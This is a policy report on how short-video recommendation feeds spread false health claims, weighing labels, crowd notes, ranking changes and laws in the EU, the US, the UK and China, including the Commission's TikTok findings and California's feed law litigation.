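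Some of those 83 are errors only if the label was meant as a warning. "Learn the facts about COVID-19" can also be read as a general pointer to information, which would do no harm on an accurate video. The judgments about missing labels are also debatable. For example, the researchers thought a label about side effects was needed on one of the 17 videos, which showed a woman on a couch with the text "When you take the covid-19 vaccine". But even as a general pointer, the label can't help viewers tell the World Health Organization's videos from false ones if it appears on both, and viewers may learn to ignore it.

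The wording of labels may matter too. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* summarises theories of health communication which hold that frightening messages change behaviour when they also tell people something useful to do, and otherwise tend to produce avoidance or distrust. This suggests that a label on a false measles video should say where to get vaccinated as well as warn that the video is wrong, though these theories concern frightening messages in general, not labels on short videos.

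TikTok's rules provide for prompts that ask people to reconsider before they share a video with unconfirmed claims. These prompts can reduce how many people receive the video from a friend, and fewer shares may also lower its ranking slightly. But most viewers never try to share a video, so they never see the prompt. The feed can keep recommending a video that promotes a false cure if people watch it to the end, even if nobody shares it.

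#### Notes written by users

Crowd-written notes are meant to correct false posts without leaving the decision to a company or a fact-checker. On X, volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025, and TikTok began testing its own version, Footnotes, there.

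Volunteers may be able to help. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* cites evidence that ordinary users write a large share of the replies that counter misinformation. Requiring agreement also makes it harder for one camp to attach notes to everything it dislikes.

The same requirement can delay a note or prevent it from appearing, especially on a subject such as vaccines, where the two camps may never agree. Suppose a false video gets a million views, 80% of them in the first two days, and a note appears at the start of the third. At most 200,000 of those views can include the note. If half of those viewers swipe away before reading it, viewers read the note in at most 100,000 of the million views. Volunteers also tend to write about videos that many people are arguing over, so a dull but dangerous claim about a heart drug might never get a note.

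### Limiting repetition

A company could cap the share of a feed that any one subject takes up. The cap would apply to true and false videos alike, so no one would have to judge accuracy. It would slow the feedback loop in which watching videos on a subject brings more of them, and it would help people distressed by the videos, whether accurate or false.

TikTok says it already replaces some videos when the top of the ranking is too repetitive, but in some feeds nearly half the videos were still about one subject. Sports betting reached 44.5% of videos in Kaplan and colleagues' accounts, even though TikTok restricts some gambling content in the feed. Mental health reached about the same share in accounts that lingered on such videos, but not in those that avoided them. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to what it calls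 the "rabbit hole effect".

How much a cap on health videos would reduce misinformation depends on which videos it removes. Suppose 40 of every 100 videos in a user's feed are about health, 4 of those are false, and the cap is 20. If the system drops 20 health videos at random, about 2 false ones remain. But a system that ranks by predicted engagement will drop the 20 with the lowest predicted engagement. If the false videos hold the user's attention best, all 4 could stay, and the false share of the user's health videos would double from 10% to 20%.

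A cap would also frustrate people with good reasons to watch many videos on one subject. A woman just diagnosed with type 1 diabetes may want to watch almost nothing but videos about it for a month. She could still search for them, but for some health questions search returns far more misinformation than the feed seems to.

### Ranking by something other than watch time

The most far-reaching proposal is to change the criteria used to rank videos. A platform could ask a sample of users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict their answers, and add that prediction to the video's ranking score. It could also have software rate each video for qualities such as usefulness.

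Several field experiments have tested ranking changes from outside the platforms by reordering people's feeds in the browser. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) summarises one in which people used a language model to reorder their feeds according to 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, and another in which researchers moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility lower in the feed.

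*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports the largest of these tests. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ranking algorithms or a control group. The main finding was that the new rankings reduced political polarisation without reducing engagement.

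That result is encouraging, because companies usually worry most about losing engagement. However, 45% of the people who installed the extension removed it within a week, and only 31% still had it the following January. If some people left because they disliked their new feed, the results from those who stayed would overstate how acceptable the rankings were. The posts were also mostly text and images viewed on desktop computers, and the outcome was unrelated to health. A new ranking might do worse in a short-video app, where watch time is a larger part of what the company measures and sells.

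A further problem with health misinformation is that people may sincerely value a video that misinforms them. In the kidney-stone example, the false cure leads by 1.2 points. Suppose the platform adds to each video's score a weighted prediction, from 0 to 1, of whether the viewer will call it useful. If the prediction is 0.8 for the urologist's video and 0.5 for the false cure, the weight must be more than 4 points for the urologist's video to come first. If a viewer would find both videos equally useful, no weight would put the urologist's video first. The students who rated the false ADHD videos as more expert than the accurate ones might well have called the false ones more useful too.

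Ranking videos by users' stated preferences should help more for people who watch things they wish they hadn't, such as a patient with anorexia who can't look away from dieting videos. If she could say that she never wants to see another, following her answer would greatly improve her feed, whether or not the videos contained false claims.

Browser extensions could also help researchers test how false health videos affect real users without showing anyone more of them. Researchers could remove these videos from the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and compare what the two groups believed and did. Kaplan and colleagues cite figures showing that around two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, so an extension that works only in a desktop browser would miss most viewing. The extension would also need a classifier good enough to remove false videos but keep those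 in which doctors rebut them.

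## What the law can require of feeds

Laws on feeds mostly regulate how an app chooses videos, or whom it may choose them for, rather than false claims that are otherwise legal. A man who falsely says on TikTok that his drink dissolves kidney stones may break advertising law if he sells it. If he believes the claim and is not selling the drink, posting the video is usually legal, and in most countries TikTok may recommend it.

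The table shows where the main legal requirements would act on the path from a user's interest to his video.

| Requirement | Where | What it acts on | Covers false health claims shown to adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | EU | Whatever the platform decides to change, including ranking | Yes, as a risk to public health |
| Offer a feed without profiling | EU, China | Matching of videos to the user's history | Indirectly, for adults who switch |
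| Limit personalised feeds for minors | New York, California | Matching of videos to the user's history | No |
| Keep listed harms out of children's feeds | UK | Which videos are eligible | No |
| Pay damages for harm | US | The company's incentives | Rarely |
| Check creators' credentials | China | Who can post health advice | Yes |
| Admit auditors and researchers | EU | Nothing directly | Yes, as a subject of study |

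No published evaluation seems to show that any of these requirements has reduced the number of false health videos people see. Some of the requirements have only just taken effect, and the regulators who have tested feeds were looking for other harms.

### Duties to assess and reduce risks

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those to public health, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. The preamble lists coordinated disinformation about public health as a possible source of risk, so a false claim can contribute to a risk without being illegal. The platform chooses the remedy,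 which could be demotion, labels or a new ranking formula.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, made three preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, none of them about false health claims. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced the first, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took too much time and skill to use. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll and adapt the recommender system. Ending autoplay could reduce exposure to health claims by letting viewers decline a video before hearing it, though the cover image can also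 contain the claim.

In July the European Commission turned to minors' accounts. The November finding came closest to health misinformation, because it concerned the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, and officials cited trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". They argue that such videos do harm through repetition, whether or not they are true. Some were probably false, given how many nutrition posts Zeng and colleagues rated inaccurate.

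The Commission also concluded that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that a refresh helped only briefly, and that "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' tests partly support this, since some feeds returned to a rejected topic when the account resumed watching it. The Commission's statement sounds stronger because it doesn't mention the user going back. But outsiders can't check it, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This makes sense for enforcement, but it means that the finding adds little to the public evidence so far.

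TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The company can still challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

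Others want the EU to go further. In *Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA is a good step* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the first finding. Dittmer draws on research by Amnesty International in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) and argues for clear, binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes.

#### What counts as an effective measure

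How well a duty to reduce risk works depends on the evidence a regulator accepts. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok acknowledged that such repetition could harm well-being even when every video complied with its rules. It rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and social comparison, giving the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

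TikTok supported the lower rating partly with counts of the self-harm and dangerous-challenge videos it had removed. But its main safeguard against repetition works on videos that stay up, so the number of removals would be the same whether a user got two sad videos in a row or twenty. Isola adds that TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, and that it measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by whether the tools change people's feeds.

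TikTok may have had much better evidence. Martin, citing Bloomberg, writes that an internal review described a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026 US senators demanded answers from TikTok about his death.

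If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show what the changes did. Regulators could require companies to hand over any such comparisons they have made. For health misinformation, the company would also need to label a sample of videos as true or false, which is harder than counting videos about sadness.

#### Taking watch time out of the ranking

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as how long they watch. Martin reports that the Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Isola expects a separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, to give consumers effective ways to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

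In the kidney-stone example, dropping watch time would erase the false cure's lead. Watch time contributed 1.8 points to the urologist's score and 3.0 to the false cure's. Without it, both videos would score 1.5, and whichever got slightly more likes or comments would come first.

Relying on likes would help people who watch a video promoting a false cure because it appals them, but it would do less for a patient who believes the video and likes it. It would also give the feed far less data, because likes are rare.

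### A feed that ignores the user's history

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it said people who turned off personalisation would see popular videos from where they live and around the world. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require apps to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Apps must also let users delete the tags the system has attached to them.

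Switching to the popular feed breaks the feedback loop, because watching one parasite-cleanse video no longer brings more. It doesn't keep out false videos that are already popular. Suppose false health claims make up 3% of the feed for the tenth of users who watch the most health videos, 0.5% for everyone else, and 1% of the popular feed. The average across all users is 0.75%. If everyone switched, the heaviest viewers would see two-thirds fewer false claims, but the average would rise to 1%.

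The numbers are invented, but the second effect is plausible. In the offline tests described earlier, lists of popular items amplified content with warnings more than personalised methods did. An audit could settle this for a given app by copying one account's history to several others and switching personalisation off in half of them.

The option of a feed without profiling can't do much if hardly anyone uses it, and the EU Act doesn't make it the default for adults. Its design also matters, because a user who has to make the same choice every time they open the app will probably give up. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from discarding a user's choice of such a feed.

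### Limits on children's feeds

New York and California go further for minors by restricting the personalised feed itself. New York's SAFE for Kids Act covers platforms that offer an "addictive feed" as a significant part of their service. Its final rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) explains that a platform must establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's verified consent, before supplying such a feed.

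California's SB 976 is similar. It defines an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritises users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Platforms may not give such a feed to anyone they know is a minor unless a parent consents, and from 1 January 2027 they must also assess whether users are minors. If a parent allows the feed, the default limit is an hour a day. A minor watching at the pace of the TikTok users who donated their records would still see about 200 videos in that hour.

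Feeds of followed accounts and search results can fall outside both laws. A 15-year-old who lingers on skincare videos would no longer be shown an acne "detox" because of that lingering, but she could still search for one. The highest measured rates of health misinformation were in search results, for alternative-medicine searches about breast cancer. Neither law protects the adults who run those searches, and the laws may affect them only by requiring them to prove their age.

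The UK's Online Safety Act instead regulates children's feeds by content. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from listed kinds of harm. In its codes, the regulator Ofcom tells services with risky recommender systems to keep material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. The Act also lists content that encourages people to take harmful substances. This category would probably cover a video telling children to eat apricot seeds. It would not cover a useless but harmless cold remedy, or most false claims about vaccines.

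The UK Act also leaves out most health misinformation shown to adults. The government dropped planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults before Parliament passed the law. The Act makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause harm, but someone who promotes parasite cleanses and sincerely believes in them meets neither condition.

Supporters of the American laws regard personalised feeds as a hazard in themselves. In MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls such feeds habit-forming and harmful to children. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media described New York's law and rules as groundbreaking.

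Platforms say the rules would take away much of what people value in their apps. Meta said California's restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that New York shouldn't take over decisions that belong to parents. The group sued in November 2026, arguing that the rules would burden adults' privacy and cut minors off from information.

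New York's rules address the privacy objection by requiring a way to check age without a government ID and by limiting how companies can use the data. The objection about lost information is harder to answer. A teenager who can't ask her parents about contraception may find good advice in a personalised feed before she knows what to search for, and a law that applies regardless of content removes that advice along with the bad advice.

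### Whether a feed is speech

The First Amendment limits what American states can require, so the companies' cases depend partly on whether a feed is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove, label or demote posts under its own content standards as expression. The Court did not decide whether a feed that responds solely to how each user behaves is also expression.

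That question came before a federal court in San Jose when Meta, TikTok and Google challenged California's law. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused to suspend the restrictions on personalised feeds while the cases continued. TikTok had argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly that each video fits the company's values and will inform or entertain the viewer. The judge replied that TikTok does not choose videos to express that message. Its software predicts what will hold each user's attention, and showing someone a series of cat videos, for example, does not express the view that cats are good because the feed is a "mirror" of the user's apparent interests.

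Judge Davila contrasted this with content moderation, in which people write rules about what they consider unacceptable. Those rules reflect a moral judgment, and California's law exempts moderation. The companies said the two processes were too intertwined to separate, but Davila found that moderation screens videos first and personalisation then ranks what remains.

Personalised ranking and moderation are harder to separate than the ruling suggests. If TikTok multiplied the score of a video suspected of promoting a false cure by 0.7, it would be expressing a judgment about the video within the personalised ranking. The law wouldn't forbid this, because it exempts moderation. But a state that *ordered* TikTok to demote false cures would be regulating the part of the system that the judge considered expressive. On the judge's reasoning, the rules easiest to defend in court are those that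 apply regardless of whether a video is true.

The companies are appealing. In August 2026 Davila also refused to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). Lecher (2026), in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, reported in November that the companies were still trying to stop the law before January. An earlier challenge by NetChoice had reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court described a spectrum of feeds, from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them, and said each platform's system needed to be examined separately.

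Civil-liberties groups disagree about California's "addictive feeds" law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that it stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users without a parent's permission (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center supported California, arguing that the companies rank posts by evaluating users, without regard to what the posts mean.

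### Suing a platform over what it recommends

Lawsuits could change feeds indirectly, by making harmful recommendations expensive. The main obstacle in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Section 230 covers other people's speech, and the court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech.

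This fits badly with the California ruling. If the For You feed is TikTok's speech, the Constitution may shield it from California's law while Section 230 leaves it open to lawsuits. If the feed only reflects users' behavior, California can regulate it more easily, but the argument that won in Philadelphia is weaker. The two courts considered different questions and facts, so both could be right about the law they applied. But companies and their opponents now have reasons to describe the same software in opposite ways.

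Section 230 doesn't necessarily protect a company from going to trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined to hear an early appeal by Meta in a large group of addiction cases, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. The court said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued. Because the plaintiffs complain of addiction, a win for them would make companies liable for features that hold attention, whatever the videos say.

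Someone harmed by a false health claim would have a harder case even without Section 230. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with a reference book. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, because such a duty would discourage people from publishing ideas. A woman who delayed chemotherapy after watching videos that promoted false cures would face the same objection. She would also have to prove that TikTok's recommendations caused the delay, which she couldn't do from her viewing record.

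### Credentials for people who give health advice

China tries to intervene before a video reaches the recommender system. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told platforms to verify the qualifications of accounts that post about medicine and to display those qualifications on the account's page. The same notice covered finance, education and law.

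A rule like this could exclude many sources of false claims. A strict version would have stopped most of the influencers in Shine and Minehan's study from giving nutrition advice, because they had no verifiable qualifications. It could also block AI-generated doctors if the platform checked that the person in the video was the person named on the certificate.

A rule based on qualifications would miss weakly supported claims by people who have them, such as the health professionals in Kang and colleagues' study. It would also silence unlicensed patients who describe their illness accurately, unless the platform could separate experience from advice, which is hard to do when, for example, a woman explains how she manages her diabetes.

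Credentials also do not help a doctor whom the authorities believe to be wrong. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for making false statements after he warned colleagues about cases of a SARS-like illness. The illness was COVID-19, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand after he died of it.

### Audits and access to data

Two other parts of the Digital Services Act could show where to intervene, though neither stops a feed from leading a user from an interest in a topic to a false video about it. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. These audits check whether a company has met its duties, so an auditor can pass a risk assessment even if no one has counted the false health claims in a feed.

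Article 40 may prove more useful because it lets researchers studying systemic risks apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A separate provision entitles researchers to public data, such as view counts. Also in October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made that data too hard to obtain.

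Researchers could use internal data to answer questions that test accounts and donated records can't. TikTok knows whether each view came from the feed, a search or a friend's message. It also knows which videos it has barred from recommendation, so researchers could find out whether anti-vaccine videos were missing from test accounts' feeds because of moderation or because few were available. They could also check the effect of demotion by comparing a video's audience before and after it was demoted.

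Companies can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and access may take a long time. Even if a platform handed over a complete record of what it showed to ten million people, researchers would still have to rate the videos, because the platform can't supply an agreed list of which claims were false.

### Who decides what is false

The U.S. Surgeon General's 2021 advisory called on platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms to avoid amplifying misinformation, and to give researchers better data. The case for limiting amplification is strong when a claim is both plainly wrong and dangerous. Free inquiry, on any reasonable view, does not require an app to recommend apricot seeds to cancer patients as a cure. Platforms already make such decisions under their own rules, often with less public explanation than a regulator would have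 to give.

It is hard to set a standard that works for claims that are less obviously false. Official advice is the most convenient standard, but it can change for good reasons. Early in 2020, US health officials advised most people not to wear masks, then reversed themselves in April. A video from March urging everyone to wear a mask would have contradicted official advice, but it would have been closer to what the same officials said a few weeks later.

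Official advice can also change for political reasons. In November 2025, under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. Large studies had found no link, and that research had not changed. A law that tied every platform to official advice could have pushed YouTube to allow American videos blaming the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for autism, a claim its own policy bans, or even to treat a paediatrician's rebuttal as misinformation.

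A law could define misinformation by the evidence instead of by what officials say, as the National Academies' definition does. California tried something like this in 2022 with a law that let the state's medical board discipline doctors for giving patients false information about COVID-19 that contradicted the "contemporary scientific consensus". In January 2023 a federal judge blocked the law for the doctors who had sued, finding the standard too vague for them to know what they could say. California repealed it later that year. The law applied only to advice that licensed doctors gave their own patients, which states have more power to regulate than videos by strangers.

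Governments can also pressure platforms informally. Two states and several individuals sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the government was responsible for the harm they alleged. The Court therefore didn't decide where persuasion becomes censorship.

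The EU limits the state's direct role in the decision by letting the platform choose the remedy while the Commission assesses the process. Officials told reporters in November that the TikTok case was not about removing content. Critics, including the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee, say that a company facing a fine of 6% of its revenue will suppress lawful speech to be safe. Their concern about the incentive is reasonable, because a regulator that punishes a company only for missing false videos gives it little reason to avoid flagging accurate ones.

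#### Do rules on design avoid the problem?

Rules on feed design mostly avoid the need to judge health claims. A regulator doesn't need to know whether sunscreen causes cancer to ban autoplay, require a feed without profiling or stop an app from treating watch time as a sign of interest. These rules stay the same if official health advice changes, and a government with fringe views about vaccines can't use them to promote those views.

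Regulating repetition can still involve judgments about content. The Commission had to decide that a run of videos about sadness or body image was worth investigating and that a run about football wasn't. Someone also has to choose the themes that a rule against repetition covers. Deciding that a subject can become harmful when repeated is less contentious than deciding which claims about it are true, but the resulting rule can still reduce the reach of a patient who talks honestly about depression.

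Content-neutral design rules treat accurate and false videos alike, so they can help with health misinformation only if the feature they restrict favours false videos. Nobody has shown that watch time does this in a real feed. If false and accurate videos hold attention equally well, a ban on using watch time would change how many health videos people see but not the proportion that are false.

To find out, someone would still have to judge which videos were false. But researchers could judge a sample of videos, publish their reasons and correct their mistakes. Those mistakes would not cause any creator to lose an audience.
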